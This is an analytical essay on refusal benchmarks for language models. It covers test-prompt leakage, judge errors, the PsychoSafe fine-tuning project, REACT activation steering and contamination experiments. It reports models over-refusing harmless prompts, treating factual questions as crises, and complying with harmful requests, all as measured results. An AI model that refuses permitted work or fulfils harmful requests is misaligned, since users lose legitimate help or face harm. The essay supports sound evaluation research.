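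The same problem appears in plain text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested published versions of Tülu 3 from three successive stages of its training. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmful requests fell slightly, from 100% to 96%, while refusals of harmless ones fell from 45% to 16%. The model had become much better at telling the two apart, but a test with only harmful prompts would have shown a small decline in safety.

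Models can also score well because they don't understand the request. Mistral couldn't read a second unusual format the researchers tried, so it was scored as refusing all 200 requests. Harmless prompts in the same format reveal this failure, because a model that understood them would answer most of them.

A model that can no longer answer properly can look dangerous, depending on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled many of these replies unsafe, and the measured harmfulness of one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27% to 49%. SORRY-Bench's labeling rules count gibberish as refusal, so a judge that followed them would have called the same replies safe. The researchers recommend measuring the coherence of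 a model's responses alongside its safety score.

Misunderstood prompts don't always explain a low rate of unsafe responses. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that xAI's Grok models gave fewer unsafe responses in several languages with little training text than they did in English. They suspected that the models hadn't understood the prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses they checked showed misunderstanding. Correcting for this changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than one percentage point.

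### Saturation or leakage?

Suppose a model helps with only 2% of the prompts on a refusal test. Many combinations of values in the earlier formula, S = (1 − q)U + qL, give this score, so we can't tell from the score alone how often the model would help with unseen prompts. If nothing has leaked, U is 2%, and the model refuses nearly all requests of this kind. But the model could also help with 30% of unseen prompts and refuse every leaked one, if about 93% of the test had leaked.

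HELM's three saturated tests date from 2022 to 2024, so their prompts were available before developers trained the newest models in the pool. Pass rates above 90% could come from better safety training, from test prompts leaking into the training data, or from both. If many developers train on the same public prompts, leakage can itself saturate a test.

Saturation also makes a leak harder to detect. One check is to compare a model's fulfillment rates on leaked and unseen prompts. If the rate on unseen prompts is 2%, the rate on leaked prompts can be at most two points lower. In a 440-prompt test with half the prompts leaked, that is a difference of about four responses, which could easily be chance. The comparison therefore can't show whether a leak happened, although a leak would change the score little in this case.

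HarmBench's lower average doesn't rule out leakage, either. A model could have learned to refuse all the standard items and still score modestly overall because it fails many of the copyright items.

Testing the model on new prompts of similar difficulty that no developer has seen can help separate the two explanations. If the fulfillment rate stays near 2%, the model has learned to refuse more than the old prompts, while a jump toward 30% would suggest a leak. The new prompts also need to differ in style, because a model that has learned to recognize the benchmark's wording would also refuse new prompts written the same way.

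## PsychoSafe, trained on 37 of SORRY-Bench's prompts

PsychoSafe is a 2026 project to make chatbots refuse harmful requests in a more supportive way. Its developers found 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts in their model's training data. After they removed those prompts from the test, the model refused all the remaining prompts. On XSTest, another safety test, the same model appeared to refuse far fewer harmful requests than it had before training.

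### Building the training set

Barmina and colleagues argue that a blunt refusal may prevent harm but does little for a user in a crisis. They collected harmful requests from 16 public safety datasets and kept those on five topics for which psychologists have established ways to intervene. This left 8,019 requests: 2,578 on suicide and self-harm, 1,998 on substance use, 1,740 on weapons, 1,377 on violence and 326 on sexual crimes.

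They then paired each request with a four-part response: a gentle refusal, a self-help step, details of helplines or other services, and a hopeful closing. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on these pairs. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged.

On 500 held-out requests from the same collection, the refusal rate rose from 90.6% to 100%. But the average relevance score fell from 3.9 to 3.4 out of 5, because many responses followed a generic crisis template. The model sometimes treated factual or harmless questions as emergencies.

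### How the 37 prompts got in

Barmina and colleagues attribute the overlap to PsychoSafe and SORRY-Bench both drawing on public safety datasets. But the prompts may have come directly from SORRY-Bench, which is one of the source datasets listed in their appendix. (The appendix lists 15 datasets, although the text mentions 16.) The list also includes five of the datasets from which Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench: HarmBench, StrongREJECT, SimpleSafetyTests, Do-Anything-Now and HEx-PHI.

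Those older datasets probably can't be the source of all 37 prompts, since Xie and colleagues found only 26 SORRY-Bench prompts identical to earlier ones. The other 11 or more could have come directly from SORRY-Bench or from a newer dataset that copied it. Barmina and colleagues may also have counted near copies as matches. They don't describe their matching method, so readers can't tell how many reworded prompts it would have missed.

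PsychoSafe used only requests on its five topics, which could explain why it trained on only 37 of SORRY-Bench's prompts if SORRY-Bench was a source. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so four or five relevant categories would supply 40 to 50. If the 37 did come from those categories, removing them took out most of the test's prompts on the training topics, and the remaining 403 are mainly about other topics. Results by category would help check this. The paper promises them in its main text, but its appendix breaks the results down only by linguistic mutation.

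### Results on the two tests

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that use words common in unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made by slightly editing the safe prompts. Every prompt is a single-sentence question in English. The unsafe prompts are meant to catch models that answer everything, and the researchers caution that they aren't a full safety test.

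Barmina and colleagues tested the original model with and without a system prompt that described their supportive approach. The table compares these results with those of the fine-tuned model, which had no system prompt.

| Measure | Original model | Original model, supportive prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench fulfillment, 403 base prompts | 17.1% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| SORRY-Bench fulfillment, average of 19 mutations | 25.4% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
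| XSTest, unsafe prompts refused | 59.0% | 78.5% | 17.0% |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 13.2% | 24.0% | 3.6% |

A result of zero out of 403 is compatible with a true fulfillment rate of up to about 0.7%. When the requests were mutated to include a logical argument for answering, the original model helped with 59.3% of them and the fine-tuned model with almost none. Across three system-prompt settings, the fine-tuned model gave 22,971 responses to mutated prompts, and the judge labeled nine as fulfillment. Barmina and colleagues read those nine and found only garbled or half-translated text.

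The drop on XSTest is much too large to be sampling noise. It also appeared when the team repeated the training on a related 35-billion-parameter model. That model's fulfillment rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 17.9% to 0.0%, while its refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 59.5% to 19.0%. The drop is therefore unlikely to come from one unlucky training run, but both experiments used the same training data and judges.

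### What the 37 prompts could have changed

The original model helped with 69 of the 403 remaining prompts (17.1%). On the full 440-prompt test, its rate would be between 15.7% (69/440), if it refused all 37 removed prompts, and 24.1% (106/440), if it helped with all of them.

Barmina and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to refuse those 37 prompts, so it would probably have scored 0% on the full test too. The improvement would then have been 15.7 to 24.1 points, compared with the 17.1 they reported.

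Memorizing only the 37 prompts would have had a small effect. By the first section's formula, a model that refused all 37 but still helped with 17.1% of the others would score 15.7%. The fine-tuned model helped with none of the others, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than memorizing those 37.

### What removing copies leaves open

Barmina and colleagues removed the 37 shared prompts from the test but not from the training data, so the model could still apply what it had learned from them to the other 403. Spiesberger and colleagues saw this kind of carryover between the two halves of a reasoning test. The 37 prompts were about 0.5% of PsychoSafe's training examples, so they probably had little influence by themselves. But the rest of the training prompts also came from public safety datasets, and many may resemble SORRY-Bench's in wording or style.

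Reworded copies probably don't explain the zero either. The training data would need a reworded version of each of the 69 prompts that the original model had answered, which is unlikely because SORRY-Bench has 44 categories and PsychoSafe covers five topics. The model must have learned something broader. It may have become better at recognizing harmful requests in general, or learned what prompts in safety datasets look like. Either would produce a zero on the 403 prompts, so the result doesn't show which one happened.

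XSTest isn't on PsychoSafe's list of sources, so it could help show whether the improvement carried over. Its result suggests that the improvement didn't, but the gap between the two tests could have other causes.

### Five training topics

Barmina and colleagues attribute the poor XSTest result to weak generalization beyond the five training topics. The model's Hugging Face download page, *Qwen3.5-27B-psysafe*, gives the same explanation and states that the model acts as "a normal helpful assistant" on other subjects.

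The SORRY-Bench result doesn't fit this account. Fifty of the benchmark's prompts ask for advice on subjects such as law and medicine, and many models answer some of these. Removing the 37 prompts left at least 13 of them, and the fine-tuned model refused every one. A model that behaved normally outside its five topics would probably have answered at least a few.

XSTest also covers some of the training topics. When Röttger and colleagues tested an early Mistral model, the unsafe prompts it answered included ones about illegal drugs, self-harm and violent assault. PsychoSafe's model refused 100% of held-out requests on its training topics, so it should have refused these too. Another 50 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts concern discrimination or privacy, which are outside the training topics. Even if the model had stopped refusing all 50, its refusal rate would have fallen by 25 points, not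 42.

Narrow training might explain why refusals didn't increase on other topics, but not why they fell. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, but if that had happened here, the fulfillment rate on SORRY-Bench should have risen as well.

### A familiar style

SORRY-Bench's base prompts are instructions, while XSTest's are questions. A model that had learned to refuse prompts written like those in its training data might do well on SORRY-Bench and badly on XSTest.

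The mutation results count against a simple version of this explanation. The model refused requests written in slang, in Tamil and with long persuasive arguments, which look little like the base prompts. The PsychoSafe training data also contains short questions, so the question form wasn't new to the model. The reported over-refusal rate on XSTest fell, but it should have risen if the model had merely learned to react to alarming words, because XSTest's safe prompts contain many of them.

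Barmina and colleagues left out only one of SORRY-Bench's 20 mutations, the one that turns each instruction into a question. That mutation would have tested this explanation directly.

### Two judges

The team judged SORRY-Bench responses with the benchmark's own fine-tuned Mistral 7B, and XSTest responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, using instructions written by XSTest's developers. A supportive response that declines a request and then offers advice might count as a refusal under one judge and an answer under the other.

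A supportive refusal should count as a refusal on both tests. Supportive advice isn't fulfillment under SORRY-Bench's rules, and XSTest counts a response that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. Barmina and colleagues also counted XSTest's partial refusals as refusals. But a small judge may not apply the rules correctly.

Even GPT-4, a large model, made many mistakes on this task. Röttger and colleagues compared its labels with their own for five model setups and found that it undercounted refusals of unsafe prompts in all five, by 8.5 to 28 percentage points. It was especially poor at spotting responses that mixed refusal with help.

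The choice of scoring method can matter even more. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a program that looked for stock opening phrases counted 53.5% of responses to unsafe XSTest prompts as refusals, while WildGuard, a model trained to classify responses, counted 97.5% of the same responses. That 44-point difference is slightly larger than PsychoSafe's 42-point drop, although it involved another model and a cruder method.

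PsychoSafe's judge may have missed many refusals even before the fine-tuning. It found that the original Qwen model refused only 59% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. For a rough comparison, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B to look for a harmless need behind a sensitive request and answer that. Such training might be expected to make refusals less common, but their model refused 86% of the unsafe prompts, and Llama Guard rated all of its other responses safe.

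Manoranjan and colleagues also describe this kind of error with another of their models, Phi-4. It declined an unsafe request and then answered a harmless version of it, and their judge counted the response as compliance. PsychoSafe's template similarly follows a refusal with practical advice.

A judge that counted supportive refusals as answers would also understate over-refusal. After fine-tuning, refusals fell from 118 to 34 on unsafe prompts and from 33 to 9 on safe ones, a drop of just over 70% in both cases. The model may have refused the same prompts as before, with the judge detecting fewer than three in ten of those refusals, or it may have become more likely to answer XSTest's questions in general.

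The strongest evidence against judge error as the explanation is that the original model had a 78.5% refusal rate with the supportive system prompt. That prompt asked for the same four-part structure, so the judge can evidently recognize some supportive refusals. But the prompted model adapted its responses more closely to each user, while the fine-tuned one relied on stock wording that may have confused the judge more. If the fine-tuned model had really refused everything, the judge would have had to miss 83% of its refusals to produce this result, far more than GPT-4 missed.

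Judging errors probably explain part of the gap, since they are consistent with both the low refusal rate on familiar topics and the surprisingly low over-refusal. The published rates are not enough to determine how large that part is.

### Separating the explanations

The easiest check is to read the 166 responses to unsafe XSTest prompts that the judge labeled as answers and sort them into real help, supportive refusals and irrelevant replies. If most are supportive refusals, the apparent drop in safety is mainly a judging error. The responses to safe prompts need the same check, because they may contain hidden over-refusals.

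In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators disagreed about roughly 11% of responses to XSTest prompts. WildGuard matched them on 96.3% of the responses they agreed on, so it could serve as a common judge for both tests once someone had checked it on PsychoSafe's template.

If the model really did help with many of the unsafe requests, researchers could test whether topic or style was the cause by writing harmful requests on the five training topics and on other topics, each phrased both as an instruction and as a question. If the narrow range of training topics is the cause, the model should refuse requests on those five topics in either form and help more with the rest. If style is the cause, it should refuse instructions on any topic but answer many of the questions. Each request would need a harmless counterpart to show whether the model also refuses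 safe requests.

Measuring the effect of shared sources would require retraining. In PsychoSafe's training data, researchers could replace the prompts from SORRY-Bench and the five datasets the two share with an equal number of new ones on the same topics. They would then train models on the original and revised data, using several random seeds, and test them on the same 403 prompts. If the models trained on the revised data helped with more of those prompts, shared sources would explain part of the original score of zero. If both versions scored near zero, the shared sources weren't necessary for that result, though similar style could still be the cause if the new prompts imitated the old ones.

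## REACT, tested on related and unrelated prompts

PsychoSafe's two tests differed in their judges and phrasing as well as their sources, so they couldn't show how a shared source affects a score. A cleaner comparison comes from *REACT*, an October 2026 paper on making reasoning models safer. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *REACT* tested the same models, with the same judge, on harmful prompts related to their training data and on unrelated prompts from a different benchmark. The improvement was larger on the unrelated prompts.

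### How steering data can leak

REACT uses activation steering, which nudges a model's internal state toward safer answers while it is responding and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give the basic operation as

h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer, v is a fixed list of the same length, called the steering vector, and α sets the strength of the nudge.

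Researchers find v by running the model on contrasting examples and comparing its internal states. The prompts in those examples are training data, so benchmark prompts can leak into them just as they can into fine-tuning data. The choice of examples also affects how often the model refuses. *Genesis Steering* (2026) derived vectors from different sets of 128 examples and tested each on 100 OR-Bench prompts. At the same nominal strength, Llama 3.1 8B refused 70% of the prompts with one vector and 99% with another.

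A steering vector is less able than fine-tuning to memorize prompts. It shifts the model in the same way on every prompt, so it can't store a separate refusal for each one. But it can pick up whatever the training prompts have in common, including their source and style.

A side experiment in *REACT* tested whether a simple classifier could tell safe reasoning from unsafe reasoning using an 8-billion-parameter model's internal state. On two test sets where the safe and unsafe examples came from different datasets, the classifier separated them almost perfectly from the first token of the reasoning. The developers attribute this to differences in source or format. When both kinds of examples came from the same collection, the classifier scored between 0.81 and 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

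### CAST's "unseen" test prompts

Lee and colleagues' method, CAST, uses two vectors. Adding the first makes the model more likely to refuse, and the second is used to detect prompts that look harmful, so that the first is added only for those prompts. The refusal vector comes from harmless instructions with the opening words of a refusal or an agreement attached, so harmful prompts influence CAST only through the detection step.

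To build the check, Lee and colleagues contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then tested CAST on 450 "unseen" SORRY-Bench prompts and 500 unseen Alpaca instructions. Hermes 2 Pro, one of the seven models, refused 19% of the harmful prompts without CAST and 83% with it, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

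According to an appendix, Lee and colleagues gave a Mixtral model each SORRY-Bench prompt and asked for ten new ones in the same category, with a similar sentence format. The training prompts are therefore variations on SORRY-Bench's own, so the harmful test prompts were less new than "unseen" suggests.

It is unclear from the paper how the test prompts relate to these variations. If the test consists of the 450 original prompts, the training set contains an average of nine variations of each. If the test prompts are also variations, the two sets together contain ten per original. Some test prompts would then be variations of the same originals as training prompts, unless the researchers kept all variations of an original in the same set. In each of these cases, the training and test prompts come from the same source. In their slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, Lee and colleagues name SORRY-Bench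 as the source of the harmful examples and again call the test prompts unseen.

The harmless prompts in both training and testing came from Alpaca, so the check could have passed by distinguishing prompts that resemble SORRY-Bench's from prompts that resemble Alpaca's, without recognizing harm.

CAST's refusal rates may also be too high, because its scoring counts any response containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal. A response that warns the user that something is illegal and then helps anyway would count. This could raise the rates both with and without steering, so its effect on the measured improvement is unclear.

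### What REACT learned from CAST's data

REACT's vector comes from 170 prompts in CAST's public data release, each paired with a safe and an unsafe response. The developers began with the difference between the model's average internal states in the two kinds of response:

v₀ = mean(h_safe) − mean(h_unsafe)

They measured both at the third token of the chain of thought. In 123 of the 170 pairs, the two responses start with the same three tokens, so only the other 47 pairs contribute to the difference. The developers then refined the vector on 32 pairs, making the safe continuations more likely and the unsafe ones less likely. When a user sends a request, REACT adds the vector once, at the third token, and the model generates the rest without further intervention.

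A separate gate decides whether to add the vector at all. It learned from 900 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless.

### How separate the two tests are

The related test consists of 450 harmful prompts, also from CAST's release, covering the 45 categories of SORRY-Bench's first version. It may contain few or none of SORRY-Bench's own prompts. According to the tutorial for *activation_steering*, Lee's code library for CAST, two Mixtral models generated the released data to resemble the data in the original research.

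The unrelated test comes from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark with 313 harmful prompts. REACT's developers had used 40 of them while developing the method, so they tested on the other 273. They call this test source-independent.

They also searched for exact matches, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and character encoding. None of the prompts used to train the vector or the gate appeared in either harmful test. The vector and the gate shared 88 training prompts. The two tests shared only the two prompts mentioned earlier, which make up less than 1% of each test.

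The 88 shared prompts aren't in either test, so they aren't leaked test prompts, but they do mean that the gate and the vector weren't trained independently. The gate can't have inflated the results on harmful prompts by much, because it let the vector through on every StrongREJECT prompt, and removing the gate changed the score on the related pool by only 0.15 points.

Finding no exact matches is weak evidence of separation for the related pool, because CAST's variations are deliberately reworded. *REACT* acknowledges that its audit didn't cover near-duplicates.

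StrongREJECT isn't completely independent either. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), its developers wrote some prompts by hand, generated others with language models, and took the rest from earlier benchmarks. Because SORRY-Bench draws on StrongREJECT, some of the CAST variations in REACT's training data could be based on StrongREJECT prompts, and exact matching would miss them. This probably affected few prompts, since most of SORRY-Bench's prompts have no close match in the older datasets.

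Leaving out the 40 development prompts also doesn't undo the design choices the developers made while using them. Those choices might suit StrongREJECT better than other benchmarks. The effect was probably small, because the StrongREJECT score stayed between 77% and 81% when the developers applied the vector at five different layers, and between 77% and 80% when they varied its strength fourfold.

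### A larger gain on the unrelated test

*REACT* counts an output as fully safe if Llama Guard rates both the chain of thought and the answer as safe. This is stricter than rating the answer alone, so the results below aren't comparable with SORRY-Bench fulfillment rates. Each result is an average over three runs of an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built from Llama. The CAST row shows a version of CAST that REACT's developers adapted to the same model and training data.

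| Method | StrongREJECT, 273 prompts (unrelated) | CAST pool, 450 prompts (related) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.06% | 47.48% |
| CAST, same training data | 65.08% | 70.00% |
| REACT | 82.05% | 74.96% |

REACT raised the share of fully safe outputs by 53.0 points on the unrelated test, StrongREJECT, and by 27.5 points on the related one, the pool. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the developers trained the vector three more times with different seeds, the gains were 48.7 to 49.6 points on StrongREJECT and 26.1 to 26.7 on the pool. The difference doesn't seem to be due to the judge either. When one person labeled 100 pairs of outputs from each test, the share rated safe rose from 33% to 87% on StrongREJECT and from 41% to 63% on the pool.

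REACT got these results with almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests. On 500 harmless Alpaca instructions, the refusal rate was 5.4% with REACT and 5.3% without steering. With REACT's gate removed, it was 10.7%. These are short, ordinary requests, though, and the developers didn't test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

So a method's gain can be larger on an unrelated test than on one that shares a source with its training prompts. But the shared source may still have raised the score on the related pool. Suppose a vector learned from unrelated prompts would have raised that score by only 17 points. The shared source would then account for about 10 of the 27.5 points, and the gain on StrongREJECT would still be larger. Measuring this effect would require changing the training prompts and keeping the same test, whereas REACT kept the same training prompts and changed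 the test.

### Starting points and difficulty

The unsteered model did worse on StrongREJECT, which left more room for improvement. One way to adjust for this is to divide each gain by the share of outputs that weren't fully safe without steering. For REACT on StrongREJECT, that is 53.0/70.9, or 75%. The table gives this ratio for the other results, including those for two smaller models that the developers tested without the gate.

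| Model and method | StrongREJECT | Related pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, REACT's vector | 20% | 17% |
| 7B, REACT's vector | 48% | 46% |
| 8B, CAST | 51% | 43% |
| 8B, REACT | 75% | 52% |

The two smaller models' raw gains were 5 and 11 points larger on StrongREJECT, but the adjustment removes nearly all of that advantage. Most of the raw difference may therefore come from the lower starting point. On the 8B model, the advantage remains after the adjustment.

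The larger gain on StrongREJECT isn't unique to REACT, since it also appears with CAST. But after the adjustment, the gap between the tests is 8 points for CAST and 22 for REACT. Both methods used the same training data, so the relationship between training and test prompts can't explain that difference by itself. The conclusion also depends on whether one compares gains or final scores, because CAST gained less than REACT on the related pool but had a higher final score there, at 70% against 65%.

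Qwen3-8B was already fairly safe, and its starting scores on the two prompt sets were more similar. The most effective edit raised its score from 80.6% to 86.5% on StrongREJECT and from 76.7% to 78.9% on the related pool. The difference between the two gains could easily be noise, because these figures come from a single run and the unsteered model's StrongREJECT score varied between 76.6% and 81.7% over five runs.

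Dividing by the room for improvement also assumes that the remaining unsafe outputs are equally easy to fix, which may not be true. StrongREJECT includes only prompts that the latest models from major providers refused, so its requests should be clear-cut. The related pool also covers SORRY-Bench's advice categories, which are less clear-cut. A vector that strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse would probably have more effect on the clear-cut requests. A second set of judges partly supports this, finding that the steered 8B model refused 85% of StrongREJECT prompts but only 64% of the pool. Results by category would allow a comparison on similar topics, but *REACT* gives only totals for the pool.

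The way the vector works may also limit the benefit of familiar prompts. In 94% of the StrongREJECT responses that the developers checked, it changed the model's next word from "I" to "the". Changing only that word, without altering the model's internal state, reproduced about 98% of the gain. The refusals were usually closer in wording to the model's own earlier refusals than to the answers in the training data. The vector seems mainly to trigger a response the model had already learned, in much the same way on every prompt. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to particular kinds of prompt, so having training and test prompts from the same source could matter more for a fine-tuned model like PsychoSafe's.

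## Scores on leaked and unseen prompts compared

The most direct way to measure how much a leak inflates a score is to add test questions to a model's training data on purpose and see how the score changes. Researchers have done this with tests of reasoning and knowledge, but apparently not with refusal tests. The safety studies instead compare public prompts with newly written ones, and the two sets can differ in ways other than whether the model has seen them.

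### Reasoning tests added to the training data

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on worked solutions to reasoning problems. They then tested it on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.47% |
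| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.27% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.18% |

The contaminated model scored 10.8 points higher than the one trained on 15,000 clean examples. That increase was more than half of the gap between the clean model and the one trained on 1.2 million examples, though the contaminated model used about 1% as much data as the larger run.

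The 10.8 points probably understate the effect, because the contaminated model had only 10,000 clean examples. In the study's main experiment, a model trained on 10,000 clean examples scored 38.41%, which puts the inflation closer to 15 points. An average of 14% of the leaked solutions for each benchmark were also wrong. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions, and when it failed to solve a question in up to 64 attempts, the researchers used one of its wrong solutions.

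The main experiment leaked a random half of each benchmark, 622 questions in all, again with three copies of each question. Average accuracy rose from 38.41% to 47.23%. Leaking the questions later, during reinforcement learning, made no clear difference. The model scored 39.7% with the leaked questions and 40.5% without them, though this stage was short. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for a correct answer but never sees a solution.

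### Repetition and forgetting in pretraining

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) instead leaked test questions during pretraining. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, mixing in questions and correct answers from seven benchmarks, including MMLU. Of these questions, 8,000 appeared 4 times, 5,000 12 times, 2,000 36 times and another 2,000 144 times. They kept 10,000 more out of training for comparison.

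Accuracy was about one point higher on questions repeated four times than on unseen ones, and 19 points higher on questions repeated 144 times. The one-point difference is within the margin of error for groups of this size, so four repetitions may have had no effect.

To measure forgetting, the researchers inserted a separate group of questions only during the second seventh of training. By the end of training, about 150 billion tokens later, the effect of 144 repetitions had shrunk but was still statistically significant. The effects of the intermediate repetition rates were not significant, but the effect of the lowest rate was. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that this reflects differences between the groups of questions.

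The effect of a leak during fine-tuning has less time to fade, because fine-tuning comes near the end of training. Wang and colleagues trained their contaminated model for four more passes through clean data, and its average score stayed at about 47%.

### Why the detectors failed

Wang and colleagues also tried ten methods of detecting the leak. Most of them measure how confident a model is in its own response, for example with

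φ = (1/|o|) log π(o | q)

where π(o | q) is the probability the model gives to response o to question q, and |o| is the response's length in tokens. These methods assume that a model is more confident on questions it has trained on. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a leaked question above an unseen one, where 50% is guessing.

Immediately after the contaminated fine-tuning, using φ alone scored 75%, and the best method, which compares the model with a reference model, scored 89%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions reduced these scores to 61% and 80%. Further reinforcement learning brought the simpler methods close to guessing. The leak still inflated the benchmark scores. After the short round, the contaminated model averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model that had the same training.

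The reinforcement learning also made the model more confident on unseen questions, until the two groups looked alike. Wang and colleagues traced this mainly to clipping, a common rule that limits how far a single update can push the model toward or away from a response. When they removed clipping, the score of the simple method fell by 2 points instead of 14.

Detection methods did even worse on models that were already good at reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned several such models on only the leaked half of the benchmarks. One 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, but the detection method that had scored 89% now averaged 59%. There was little difference to detect because the models' confidence had risen about equally on leaked and unseen questions. They had apparently learned something that helped with both.

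*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less direct check on 100 multiple-choice questions. One copy of a model passed each question to a second copy, either in full or as several damaged rewrites. In at least some settings, many models did better with the damaged rewrites than with the full questions. The researchers took this as a sign that scattered cues had reactivated memorized test material. But several rewrites also give the model several chances to interpret the question, so a higher score doesn't prove that the question had leaked.

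### Test questions in models from 2026

Some recent models can write out test questions that are not in their input. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into chatbots. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. The paper counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which appeared in the input.

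The table shows results for two of the 20 benchmarks, HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and each model's average score on all 20. In the adjusted average, every leaked item counts as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
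| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced a typo from one of them, which is strong evidence of exposure. The method can miss leaks, because it ignores paraphrases and a model may not reproduce everything it has memorized. It can also produce false matches. All four models seemed to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but that test consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model can often infer one from the other.

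The 16.6-point drop in ERNIE's average doesn't measure how much the leaked items inflated its score, because the model could probably have solved many of them anyway. The published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K items right and 86% of the others. This six-point gap may understate the inflation, since a model that has memorized 80% of a test has probably seen the rest. Without questions known to be unseen, the inflation could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 16.6 points.

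The study also found signs of leakage in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that works as an agent. An automatic judge found that its output on 9 of 63 programming tasks included requirements that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. The judge found this on one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

None of the 20 benchmarks tests refusal. The same method would give weaker evidence on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, because their plain prompts have no answer options or correct answer to match, and a match on one short sentence is more likely to be a coincidence. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, matching the question alone flagged up to 4.7% of items, while the full rule flagged none.

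### What should carry over to refusal

All of these experiments used tests of ability. A refusal test has no answer key to memorize, so their numbers can't simply be transferred.

In the contamination experiments that raised scores, the model trained on questions together with solutions or answers. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench publish requests without refusals, so a model pretrained on them learns what the requests look like but doesn't learn to decline them. It might even learn to follow one harmful request with another, just as ERNIE followed one test question with the next. The effect of repetition in pretraining is therefore weak evidence about refusal. A leak should lower the fulfillment rate mainly when the training data pairs the prompts with refusals, as safety fine-tuning data does.

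Training on leaked prompts paired with refusals may take fewer repetitions to raise scores than training on a leaked knowledge test, because refusal is the correct response to every prompt. For the same reason, the effect should spread more easily to unseen prompts from the same benchmark.

That spread makes it harder to interpret a comparison of leaked and unseen prompts. Suppose a model helps with 30% of a benchmark's prompts and then trains on refusals to half of them. Afterwards it helps with 2% of the leaked half and 5% of the unseen half. The gap between the halves is only three percentage points, but the overall rate has fallen by 26.5 points. Only a test with prompts from an independent source could show whether the model had become safer in general, and the same is true of PsychoSafe's zero on SORRY-Bench.

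The size of the effect also depends on the fulfillment rate a model starts with, because that rate can't fall below zero. The 15 points that Wang and colleagues' model gained therefore can't be used to predict how much a leak would change a refusal score.

Confidence-based detection would probably work even worse on refusals. Many refusals use stock phrases, and a well-trained model is likely to assign these high probability whether or not it was trained on the prompt.

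Refusals learned from leaked prompts may also fade differently from leaked answers. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless data, with three random seeds each. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions weakened refusal in all 21 resulting models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Data from narrower tasks mostly had little effect. Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore undo some of what a model learned from leaked prompts. But if refusals of leaked prompts lasted longer than other refusals, the same fine-tuning would make the benchmark score more misleading. The study doesn't compare refusals of leaked and unseen prompts.

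### Guard models on public and new prompts

The closest safety studies involve guard models, classifiers that flag harmful text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Every model did worse on the new prompts.

However, by Young's totals, about 500 of the public prompts (38%) are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones (7%). Most guard models are good at passing harmless prompts, which raises their accuracy on the public pool. The last two columns below correct for this by estimating accuracy on harmful prompts alone, assuming that each model handled harmless prompts equally well in both pools.

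| Guard model | Public, all 1,300 | New, all 145 | Public, 800 harmful (estimate) | New, 135 harmful (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
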